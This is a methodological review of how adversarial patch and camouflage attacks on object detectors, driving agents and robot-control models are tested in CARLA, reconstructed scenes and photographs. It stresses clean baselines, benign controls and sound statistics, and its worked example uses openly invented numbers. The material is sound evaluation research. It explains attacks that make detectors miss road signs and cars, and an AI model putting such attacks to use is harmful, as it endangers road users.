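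The stopping attack depends much more on the rendering. CARLA's daylight bleached the patch's colours, and after trying to model this effect, Wong and colleagues switched off lighting on the patch. It therefore looked equally bright in sun and shade, which no printed patch would. The agents drove well in the clean runs, so it is reasonable to attribute the stops to the patch and treat the weakness as a real property of the three agents in CARLA. The clean runs do not show whether a printed patch could exploit this weakness on a road.

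## Testing on real frames and reconstructed scenes instead

Fine-tuning raises the clean baseline by changing the detector under attack. To get results for the detector people download, a researcher can leave it unchanged and make the test images more like its training photographs. The researcher can draw the attack onto photographs, rebuild a real place in 3D from photographs, or pass simulator frames through a generative model that makes them look photographic.

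### Drawing patches onto photographed signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *REAP*, drew adversarial patches onto 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs from the Mapillary Vistas dataset. Everything in each image except the patch is real. They used the outline of each sign to work out how perspective would distort a flat patch on its surface, then matched the patch to the light in the photograph:

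$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

Here $P$ is the patch's original colour values, $\beta$ is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, and $\alpha$ is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. A sign in shade has a small $\alpha$, so the patch loses contrast along with the sign. To check the method, they photographed 44 signs with and without a printed patch and compared the printed patches with drawn ones. The perspective correction was more accurate than simpler alternatives, and no other lighting correction they tried did better.

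Hingun and colleagues attacked three detectors trained on another Mapillary collection of sign photographs, so there was no shift from photographs to rendered images. They report conditional ASR and count a patch as successful if the detector misses the sign or misclassifies it.

They also ran a simpler kind of test, common in earlier work, in which they pasted a standard drawing of each sign at a random place in a photograph and rotated it by up to 15°. The table gives results in percent, for photographed signs and then drawn signs, on the version of the benchmark that groups signs into 11 classes by shape and size.

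| | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed with no patch | 20.2 / 19.8 | 17.1 / 17.0 | 12.8 / 12.7 |
| ASR, 10 × 10 inch patch | 39.2 / 73.1 | 38.9 / 88.6 | 28.0 / 56.9 |
| ASR, 10 × 20 inch patch | 56.1 / 88.3 | 52.8 / 91.1 | 38.4 / 72.6 |
| ASR, two 10 × 20 inch patches | 82.0 / 99.6 | 86.1 / 100.0 | 83.5 / 96.4 |

On photographed signs, the smallest patch failed on most images, but the largest pair succeeded on more than 80% of the signs that each detector had found. Hingun and colleagues' conclusion that existing patches fail on most images therefore fits the smallest patch but not the largest pair. They also put the success rate on undefended detectors below 28%, which is lower than any figure in their table. The table has no row for plain patches of the same size, so part of the large patches' success may come from covering the face of the sign.

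For every detector, the clean miss rates on photographed and drawn signs differed by at most half a percentage point, yet the smallest patch was about twice as successful on the drawn signs. A test can therefore have a realistic clean miss rate and still greatly overstate an attack's success.

Lighting explains some of the difference. When the researchers left out the lighting correction on photographed signs, ASR rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. They also optimised separate patches for the two tests, which may have contributed to the difference.

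Their results for detectors trained to resist patches help separate these causes. Against the defended Faster R-CNN, small patches optimised on drawn signs succeeded on 43.9% of drawn signs but only 2.7% of photographed signs. Against the defended YOLOF, they succeeded on 73.4% and 12.2%. The patches were optimised on drawn signs in both cases, so the difference must come mainly from the test images.

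Tests on photographs also need a clean baseline. The undefended detectors missed 13% to 20% of the photographed signs before anyone added a patch. With the smallest patch, Faster R-CNN's unconditional miss rate was 50.5%, 11 points above its conditional ASR.

The method also leaves the lighting partly artificial, because a single brightness and contrast correction for the whole sign cannot reproduce a shadow that falls across half of the patch. Each sign appears only as it was photographed, so the researcher cannot move the camera closer or repeat the view in fog.

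*Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) applies the same idea to a moving car by inserting virtual obstacles into real driving. It compares a real obstacle with its digital copy, using the same starting position and planned path. It reports only a small difference in perception output and braking, although the car's trajectory changed slightly. Making this comparison before adding an attack tests whether the inserted object affects the system as a real one does.

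### One detector on photographs and reconstructions

A researcher can test more than one view of a real place by photographing it from many positions and reconstructing it in 3D. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that learns the colour and density at each point in the scene. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Both methods adjust the model until its images match the photographs, and can then render views that nobody photographed.

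In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) measured how such images affect detectors trained on photographs. They reconstructed 111 scenes from nuScenes, a driving dataset, using NeuRAD, a NeRF method. They withheld some photographs from the reconstruction, rendered the same views, and ran each detector on both the photographs and the renderings. Scores are low even on photographs, partly because the detectors estimate each object's position in three dimensions. The table gives mAP in percent.

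| Detector | Photographs | Reconstruction | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58.1% |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 47.7% |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24.2% |

If a researcher compared attacked reconstructions with clean photographs, a texture with no effect would appear to cut FCOS3D's performance by 58%. An attack tested in a reconstruction therefore needs a clean baseline from the same reconstruction.

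PETR and BEVFormer are almost equally accurate on photographs, but PETR loses twice as large a share of its score on the reconstructions. The loss comes mainly from missed objects and false alarms, while the boxes that match real objects remain fairly accurate. Lindström and colleagues used NeuRAD, the best NeRF method for driving scenes at the time, and later methods may leave a smaller gap. The withheld views also lie between photographs that NeuRAD had used, which makes them easier to reconstruct.

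### Moving away from the recorded path

An attack test needs views that nobody photographed, but the reconstruction is least reliable for those views. Lindström and colleagues moved the virtual camera 1 and 2 metres sideways and corrected the ground-truth boxes to match. They ran this test on a smaller set of scenes, using detectors they had already fine-tuned to tolerate NeRF images. The scores are again mAP in percent.

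| Detector | Photographs | Reconstruction, no shift | 1 m sideways | 2 m sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 30.9 | 23.3 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| PETR | 35.5 | 27.5 | 25.4 | 22.2 |
| BEVFormer | 35.6 | 32.3 | 29.6 | 26.9 |

A 2-metre shift, less than the width of a typical traffic lane, lowered the score by 17% to 29% relative to the unshifted reconstruction. Untuned detectors might lose more.

Some of the loss may come from the shifted viewpoint rather than from poor image quality. The shift can hide one object behind another or show the road from an angle that is rare in the training data, and there are no real photographs from the shifted positions for comparison. An experiment with a model that maps lane markings and road edges suggests that unfamiliar angles matter. With the cameras turned by 90°, the model's mAP was 5.2. Adding rotated NeRF images to its training data raised this to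 17.3, although the quality of the test images was unchanged.

The range of weather is also narrower than in CARLA. Lindström and colleagues excluded night scenes and heavy rain because neural rendering could not handle lens flare or water spray.

### A printed patch and its reconstruction

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, place adversarial patches in scenes reconstructed with Gaussian splatting. They start from clean photographs of an object and optimise a patch in one view, the anchor view. They then change the colour and opacity of the existing Gaussian blobs on the object's surface and add new ones for the finer pattern. The optimisation brings the patch area closer to the attacked picture, keeps the rest of the scene close to the clean reconstruction, and keeps the new blobs near the surface. Without the surface constraint, the patch could float in front of a road sign and still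 look right in the anchor view.

To validate the method, they printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. They took an average of 305 photographs per scene, estimated the camera's position in each, and rendered the same views. They also tried a simpler method that warps a flat patch to fit the view and pastes it onto the clean reconstruction. The table gives attack success in percent.

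| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Patch in reconstruction | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2 | 31.7 | 57.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
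| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |

Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% consistency between the reconstruction and the printed patches, based on overall success rates of 45.96% and 45.26%. This figure overstates the agreement because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The average error across the eight rows is 6.3 points for the reconstruction and 19.0 for the pasted patch. The reconstruction is still clearly more accurate, especially in close views from the side, where pasting predicted 60% success for a patch that almost never worked.

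Beyond 3 metres, however, the reconstruction overstated attack success by about 70%, and the pasted patch came closer to the true rate. Yuan and Zhang suggest that errors in the reconstruction and estimated camera position matter more when the object occupies fewer pixels. They therefore focus their later analysis on near and medium distances. This is a serious restriction for driving, because a car has to recognise a stop sign from well beyond 3 metres.

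The validation also does not show whether a detector finds clean objects equally often in photographs and in the reconstruction. Yuan and Zhang compare the clean images only by pixel differences. On one of their two measures, the difference averaged 0.137 over the full frame. Lindström and colleagues found that perceptual similarity measures tracked a detector's behaviour on NeRF images better than pixel-based measures did, so a small pixel difference is weak evidence that clean detection rates match.

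The printed-patch validation tested an attack meant to make an image classifier choose a particular wrong label. As in the classifier tests by Pintor and colleagues, a weak clean baseline would add little to the success rate of such an attack. It would matter much more for an attack meant to hide an object from a detector, which the validation did not test.

Yuan and Zhang later ran such attacks on YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, using road signs in 28 reconstructed Waymo scenes. They rendered 2,457 views of each scene and measured "attack gain", the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it. This equals the percentage-point drop in the detector's success rate, which shrinks when the detector finds fewer clean signs.

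The gain in the Waymo scenes dropped quickly as the camera moved away from the anchor view. Yuan and Zhang interpret this drop as the patch losing its effect, but part of it could come from the detector failing to detect the clean sign. Plotting the clean detection rate beside the gain would show how much of the drop this explains.

The method uses mostly static scenes and does not test changes in weather, shadows, motion blur or reflections from the printed surface.

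### A reconstruction made from simulator images

*R-PGA* also uses Gaussian splatting, but mainly to design the camouflage. To compare it with other attacks, the researchers rendered images of the clean car in CARLA, reconstructed the car from them, optimised the texture on the reconstruction, and put the result back into CARLA for scoring. The paper says the method can start from real photographs, but it used CARLA images to keep the comparison fair. The low clean scores reported earlier therefore describe ordinary CARLA frames. *R-PGA* does not compare clean detection on the source images and the reconstruction.

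Ordinary Gaussian splatting lets a blob's colour change with the viewing direction, which helps it reproduce reflections. An optimiser can then give the car a pattern that changes with the viewing direction, which could invalidate the attack because paint can't reproduce it. *R-PGA* avoids this by storing the surface's own colour separately from the light falling on it and from properties such as roughness, and changing only the surface colour.

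Reconstructing the whole scene failed because too few images covered its edges, and errors in shape, material and lighting made one another worse. The researchers instead reconstructed only the car and used an image-translation model to change the lighting of the background. They trained that model on 21,600 pairs of CARLA images, so it learned how light changes in the simulator rather than on real streets.

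Both parts made the camouflage stronger in CARLA. Averaged over six detectors, AP under attack was 6.8% with the full method, 10.7% without the combined rendering of car and background, and 12.6% without the separation of surface colour and light. These scores do not measure how realistic the reconstructed car looks to a detector.

### Driving agents in reconstructed surroundings

Reconstructing a scene can also make an unusable driving test usable. *Cam2Sim* (2026) converts real driving recordings into CARLA scenes and uses Gaussian splatting to produce the camera images. In one urban scenario, a camera-based driving model completed every run with these images but consistently failed with CARLA's standard rendering. An attack test with the standard rendering would show nothing, because the model already fails without an attack.

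The experiment covers one scenario without an attack, so it supports using the reconstruction only as a clean baseline in that scenario. *DriveEnv-NeRF* (2024) checked reconstruction more directly by comparing driving agents' success rates in a NeRF of a real site with those at the site itself.

### Translating simulator frames

Image translation would keep more of the control that CARLA gives researchers. A generative model changes the light, surfaces and grain of a rendered frame to resemble those of a photograph. Researchers can still choose any camera position or weather setting, and the simulator's ground-truth boxes remain valid as long as the model does not move, add or remove a car.

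Such a model is easiest to train on pairs of images that show the same scene in both styles. CARLA's towns are fictional, so they have no matching photographs, and the model usually has to learn from simulator frames and unrelated street photographs. One common method trains a second model to translate the result back and penalises any difference from the original frame.

Lindström and colleagues provide indirect evidence that translation can capture differences that matter to a detector. They worked in the opposite direction, training a model on matched pairs to make photographs look like NeRF images, then fine-tuned their detectors on its output. BEVFormer's mAP on NeRF images rose from 29.1 to 33.0, compared with 31.7 after fine-tuning on actual NeRF images. FCOS3D also did slightly better with the translated photographs, but PETR did worse. Translating CARLA frames into photographs is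 harder because there are no matched pairs, and these results do not show how much it would raise a detector's clean baseline.

The researcher can measure how much translation improves detection by running the unchanged detector on the same clean frames before and after translation, separately for each distance, elevation and weather setting. The improvement will probably be smallest for steep views, because translation does not change the camera angle.

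The main danger is that the model will also change the adversarial texture. Street photographs contain few cars covered in strange patterns, so a model trained on them may smooth the pattern or replace it with ordinary paint. Yuan and Zhang warn that generative editing can alter the fine details an attack depends on, although they do not measure how often this happens. *R-PGA* avoids the problem by translating only the background. This keeps the texture intact, but the car, which the detector has to find, looks no more realistic than before.

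Suppose a texture's conditional ASR is 60% on the original frames and 25% after translation. The detector may have become more confident about the car, or the translation model may have erased part of the pattern. To find out which, the researcher can paste the original texture back into the translated frame, using the simulator's exact outline of the painted area and matching the texture's brightness to the new light. If the ASR returns to about 60%, the translation model probably weakened the texture. If it stays near 25%, the more realistic surroundings are the more likely cause. The researcher has to do the same with a benign control texture, because restoring any rendered pattern also restores some of the simulator's appearance.

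## What a simulator study should report

Most of the distortions described so far arise because researchers leave out numbers they already have, such as paired outcomes, confidence scores and clean failures in every condition. A benign control takes one more round of rendering, and a clean score on real data takes a set of photographs.

### The items and the errors they prevent

| What to report | Error it prevents |
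|---|---|
| The victim's training data, any fine-tuning, and the towns, car models and colours used in tuning | Applying a tuned detector's result to the version people download, or mistaking familiarity with the test scenes for accuracy |
| The clean score on photographs and on rendered frames that match the attacked ones | Counting domain shift as attack success |
| All four paired counts for each distance, angle and weather setting, with the rule for a hit | Hiding a weak condition in an average, or comparing success rates with different denominators |
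| The distribution of confidence scores on clean and attacked frames | Mistaking a small margin for a strong attack |
| Results at several score thresholds, with the clean detections recounted at each | Drawing a conclusion that holds at only one threshold |
| At least one benign control texture in the same views | Crediting the optimiser with the effect of any unusual paint |
| A separate list and count of indeterminate conditions | Scoring them as successes or as resistance, or dropping them unnoticed |

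A study should break down clean performance by condition even when the victim model is fine-tuned on simulated images. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tests decals on vehicle roofs, viewed from drone height in AirSim, another simulator built on Unreal Engine. One victim was SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model fine-tuned on the study's rendered frames. It located the vehicle in 71% of clean frames (1,800 of 2,534). From the paper's counts, the rate was 40% for a box truck (474 of 1,199) and 99% for two pickups (1,326 of 1,335), so the average describes neither kind of vehicle.

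Rescues, where a clean failure becomes a success under attack, can be just as revealing. *DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether natural-looking textures on objects such as tablecloths could disrupt simulated robot arms. It reports the number of clean successes behind every conditional ASR, so readers can recover all four paired counts. In one set of 30 runs, a robot-control model called OpenVLA-OFT completed 18 tasks with a plain reference image in the scene. With a random natural texture instead, 6 of those 18 successes became failures, a conditional ASR of 33%, but 8 of the 12 failures became successes, so the total rose to 20.

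The random-texture control has to cover each condition too. In the ALLUDE tests on an Audi, DETR's clean mAP@50 from a fixed, raised camera was 1.00 in all nine weather and lighting settings. With a texture of random colours, it stayed at 1.00 at noon but fell to 0.10 at dusk and 0.00 at night. With ALLUDE's optimised texture, it was 0.00 in all nine settings, which Phute and colleagues describe as complete evasion. Optimisation explains the whole drop at noon, but at night the random texture also reduced mAP@50 to 0.00.

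Shrestha and colleagues sensibly treat a condition as indeterminate if the victim model found no vehicle in the clean frames, and they report its ASR as undefined rather than zero. CLIPSeg, a model that outlines whatever a text prompt names, found none when the prompt was "a vehicle seen from above". Reporting zero would have suggested that CLIPSeg resisted the attack.

### Two victims on two kinds of image

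Testing one detector on rendered frames cannot show how much of the result depends on the rendering. A crossed design uses two versions of the same detector, one trained only on photographs and the other also fine-tuned on rendered frames. It tests each version on clean and attacked images of both kinds, which gives eight combinations.

Six of the eight cells need no physical attack. The four clean cells need only ordinary photographs and renders, and the simulator can supply the attacked frames for both victim detectors. The two cells with attacked photographs require someone to print the texture and put it on a car, though drawing the texture onto existing photographs is a cheaper substitute.

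| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Real-trained victim: clean photographs and clean rendered frames | The domain shift for the detector people download |
| Clean rendered frames: real-trained and tuned victim | The improvement from tuning |
| Clean photographs: real-trained and tuned victim | What the detector forgot during tuning |
| Attacked rendered frames: real-trained and tuned victim | How tuning changes attack success |
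| Real-trained victim: attack effect on photographs and on rendered frames | Whether the simulated effect carries over to a printed texture |

The photographs and rendered frames have to show the same car from the same viewpoints. A researcher without overhead photographs can limit the comparison to the angles that both sets share.

Gawroński and Czajewski's roadside-camera study reports three of the four clean scores, omitting the COCO version's score on CARLA images. The results therefore show how much the training reduced accuracy on photographs but not how much it improved accuracy on CARLA images.

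Suppose a texture is optimised separately against each detector, and its conditional ASR on rendered frames is 70% for the real-trained detector and 20% for the tuned one. Most of the apparent success then comes from the real-trained detector's weakness on rendered cars. If that detector is as confident about photographed cars as the tuned one is about rendered cars, a printed texture's conditional ASR against it would probably be closer to 20% than 70%. Attacked photographs would test that prediction.

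Shrestha and colleagues make part of this comparison. They fine-tuned ten of their eleven victim models on rendered frames and left CLIPSeg unchanged. An unoptimised decal made CLIPSeg miss 33% to 37% of the vehicles it had found without the decal, depending on the prompt. The rate was 0% to 17% for the six tuned segmentation models and 1% to 5% for the four tuned detectors. Poor recognition of rendered vehicles could explain CLIPSeg's higher rate, but so could its different design. Testing the other ten models before tuning would help to separate the two explanations.

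### How many observations a percentage rests on

The denominator of conditional ASR is the number of clean detections, so its confidence interval has to use that number as well. With $n$ clean detections and an observed rate $\hat s$, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

$$\frac{\hat s+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat s(1-\hat s)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

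where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the FCA distance table, the camouflage hid 38 of 47 detected cars in one group of 90 frames. The interval for this rate of 81% runs from 67% to 90%. Using all 90 frames as $n$ would give 72% to 88%, which is too narrow.

A simpler formula, with variance $\hat s(1-\hat s)/n$, gives a variance of zero when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. Xia and colleagues use it to calculate an interval for their average over eight combinations of robot-control model and task set. Their attack reached 100% in the combination with the weakest clean baseline, where the model succeeded in 18 of 30 clean runs. The formula therefore gives that result zero variance, but the Wilson interval for 18 out of 18 is 82% to 100%. The error hardly changes the interval for the overall average, but it would matter to anyone quoting the 100%.

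A study should also report an interval when it records no successes. Shrestha and colleagues recorded none when they photographed printed decals on die-cast vehicles. With no successes in $n$ trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the success rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$. Their limit of 13.3% corresponds to 21 trials, and they point out that it does not exclude the 12.1% they found in simulation.

An interval for a simulator result describes uncertainty about other views and scenes of the same kind, because running the same detector on the same frames again will normally give the same count. If the researcher tested every view of interest, no interval is necessary, but the result then applies only to those views.

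Frames from one scene usually resemble each other. The neighbouring directions in the FCA test were 3 degrees apart, so a car that disappears in one view will probably disappear in the next. If each scene contributes $m$ clean detections and their outcomes have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of observations is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With groups of five similar views and a correlation of 0.5, the 47 detections carry about as much information as 16 independent ones. The interval widens to about 56% to 93%.

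Large image counts can be misleading. For example, Lian and colleagues rendered 7,200 images for each car camouflage, but these show only three cars at three locations. Adding views helps show where an attack works within a scene, but estimating how well it would work elsewhere requires more scenes.

### Paired tests and resampling by scene

To test whether a texture changes detection at all, the researcher can compare flips with rescues. A texture with no systematic effect should produce about equal numbers of each. McNemar's exact test treats every changed pair as a coin toss. With $b$ flips and $c$ rescues, the two-sided p-value is

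$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}$$

with a maximum of 1. Pairs with the same outcome both times do not enter the formula, because they don't indicate a change in either direction.

The random texture in the robot test had 6 flips and 8 rescues, which gives a p-value of 0.79 and no evidence of an effect. Yet the Wilson interval for its conditional ASR is 16% to 56%, which excludes zero. Since random changes alone can push conditional ASR above zero, an interval that excludes zero is not evidence that an attack works.

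The same test can compare an attack texture with a benign control. The researcher counts the views in which the detector finds the car only with the control and the views in which it finds the car only with the attack.

McNemar's test assumes that pairs are independent, but views of the same scene are not. A permutation test avoids this assumption by swapping the attack and control labels for all views of a scene together. Repeating this for every combination of scenes shows how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur if the attack and control had the same effect. Five scenes give 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six scenes.

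The researcher can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the ASR with a bootstrap that resamples whole scenes. Each round draws as many scenes as the study had, with replacement, keeps all their frames and recalculates the ASR, including its denominator. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Resampling scenes works badly when there are very few of them. Shrestha and colleagues resampled vehicles instead of frames but had only three test vehicles. One draw in nine contains the same vehicle three times, so, as they explain, a 95% interval can exclude zero only if the effect is present on all three vehicles. Vehicles were the right unit to resample, but three were too few, even with 2,534 images.

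Resampling scenes also doesn't account for the randomness of the optimiser. Shrestha and colleagues found that, in a single run, a decal limited to colours their printer could reproduce beat one with an idealised palette on all six tuned segmentation models. After three runs of each, they could confirm the advantage on only three of the six models, and on one of the others the idealised palette did better on average.

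### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. A researcher tests a camouflage on a COCO-trained detector in ten CARLA scenes, with 12 views of each scene in each condition. The benign control is the same camouflage with its squares shuffled.

| Condition | Views | Clean cars found | Attack flips | Attack rescues | Control flips | Control rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
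| Noon, low camera | 120 | 114 | 57 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Noon, steep camera | 120 | 60 | 45 | 4 | 33 | 5 |
| Fog, low camera | 120 | 80 | 44 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| Fog, steep camera | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 480 | 254 | 146 | 11 | 65 | 13 |

The detector finds the camouflaged car in 254 − 146 + 11 = 119 views and misses it in 361, so a paper could report a success rate of 75%. But the detector had also missed the car in ordinary paint in 215 of those 361 views. Calculated the same way, the shuffled control's success rate is 58%.

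Conditional ASR is indeterminate for steep views in fog, because the detector found no clean cars there. At noon with a low camera, it is 50% for the camouflage and 11% for the control. At noon with a steep camera, the rates are 75% and 55%, and in fog they are 55% and 25%. The camouflage therefore looks most effective from a steep angle, but its advantage over the control is smallest there, at 20 points, compared with 39 at noon with a low camera and 30 in fog.

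To calculate the uncertainty for the low camera at noon, the researcher needs the counts for each scene.

| Scene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cars found | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Attack flips | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Control flips | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The camouflage hides 11 of 12 cars in one scene and 1 of 10 in another. A Wilson interval, which treats the 114 detections as independent, is 41% to 59%. An interval based on the variation between scenes is 29% to 71%, using a t-distribution because there are only ten scenes. A bootstrap interval would be slightly narrower, since the bootstrap tends to understate uncertainty when there are few scenes.

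The attack flips 45 more of the 114 detections than the control does, a difference of 39 percentage points, with an interval of 20 to 59 points by the same method. It causes more flips than the control in nine of the ten scenes and the same number in the other. Swapping the attack and control labels within scenes gives a difference at least this large in 4 of the 1,024 possible combinations, so the p-value is 0.004.

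The researcher then repeats the count at other score thresholds. The conditional ASR is 41% at a threshold of 0.3 (48 of 117) and 65% at 0.7 (62 of 96). The camouflage hides many cars at every threshold, but the exact percentage depends on the choice. The data support this sentence:

> In ten simulated scenes at noon, with a low camera and a score threshold of 0.5, the detector found 114 cars in ordinary paint. The camouflage hid 57 of them (50%; 95% interval 29% to 71%). This rate was 39 percentage points higher than with a shuffled version of the same pattern (20 to 59 points).

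These results do not support a claim that the camouflage hides 75% of cars or that it works best from above. The test also gives no information about steep views in fog. A claim about real roads would need results from the photograph cells of the crossed design.

### How current benchmarks compare

Benchmarks already measure clean performance and usually include some kind of benign control, but they handle clean failures differently.

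| Source | Treatment of clean failures | Comparison without an optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues | Divide the attacked score by the clean score | Clean images and random noise |
| Phute and colleagues | Exclude and count conditions with a clean score of zero | Ordinary paint and, in the Audi tests, a random texture |
| Yuan and Zhang | Subtract the clean failure rate, except for targeted attacks | Clean views |
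| Pintor and colleagues | Report clean accuracy separately | Clean images and random patches |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Exclude frames in which the victim fails without the decal | Unoptimised decal of the same size |
| Xia and colleagues | Exclude runs that fail without the texture | Plain image and random natural textures |

Shrestha and colleagues come closest to the protocol. They exclude clean failures, subtract the control's success rate and treat the vehicle as the unit of uncertainty. But their main results table gives rates to three decimal places without the number of clean detections each rate is based on. Xia and colleagues publish those numbers, but their interval treats all runs as independent. Each set of 30 runs actually repeats ten tasks from three starting positions.

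Lian and colleagues have released their matched PADetBench images, so anyone could rerun the detectors and compile the four paired counts. They also recognise that an attack can lower a confidence score substantially without pushing it below the threshold, so they average the results over stricter thresholds. Publishing the score distributions would show this more directly, especially since the stricter thresholds in such averages normally apply to box overlap, not confidence.

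Yuan and Zhang prefer reporting results separately for each range of distance and angle over giving a single average per scene. An average would have hidden their reconstruction's errors beyond 3 metres. Under the protocol, studies should break down their clean results in the same way.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that physical tests, which use printed or displayed patches, are often unsystematic and that an ASR over video frames does not allow a fair comparison of patches. Its protocol adds tests with a blank black screen and with random noise. Physical tests need these controls at least as much as simulated ones, because nobody can repeat an outdoor view exactly with only the patch changed.

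### Whether to require a minimum clean baseline

A benchmark could accept results only from conditions in which the victim detector finds at least 90% of clean cars. This rule would be easy to check, and clean misses could then add at most 10 percentage points to an unconditional miss rate. It would also exclude the worst cases, in which a study reports near-perfect attack success against a detector that hardly worked even without an attack.

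A cut-off on clean performance would remove night, fog and steep views, where detectors are weakest. Cars have to drive at night and in fog, and an attacker can wait for bad weather. The cut-off would also reward researchers for choosing sunny scenes, since every condition they tested would then count.

The result also depends on whether the researcher applies the cut-off to the average over all vehicles or to each vehicle separately. A 90% minimum on the average would exclude the entire SegFormer-B0 test, because its baseline is 71%, even though it located the pickups in 99% of clean frames. Applying the same minimum to each vehicle would exclude only the box truck, but the two remaining pickups are too few to estimate how the attack varies between vehicles.

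A cut-off for clean success can change the headline figures while barely changing the comparison between attacks. In the robot tests, a 70% minimum would exclude only the combination with 18 clean successes in 30 runs. The new attack's average conditional ASR would fall from 57.9% to 51.9%, and its strongest rival's from 44.7% to 38.4%, so the gap between them would go from 13.2 to 13.5 points.

If a detector passes the cut-off, weak clean performance is ruled out as the explanation for a miss under attack, but the miss may still be due to unusual paint in general rather than the attack's specific pattern. In the ALLUDE tests, DETR's clean score at night was 1.00, which would satisfy any minimum, yet a random texture reduced it to zero.

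A fixed minimum for clean performance is therefore more useful for deciding which conditions to include in a headline average than for deciding which to publish. The benchmark can set the minimum in advance, report the average with and without the weaker conditions, and keep every condition in the full table. Where the victim detector finds almost no cars in clean images, researchers can add a stronger detector. The number of clean detections is a better guide to the precision of an individual attack success percentage than the clean detection rate. A condition with 50 clean detections in 200 frames supports a more precise estimate than one with 10 in 10, where even an attack that succeeds every time has a 95% Wilson interval that starts at 72%.
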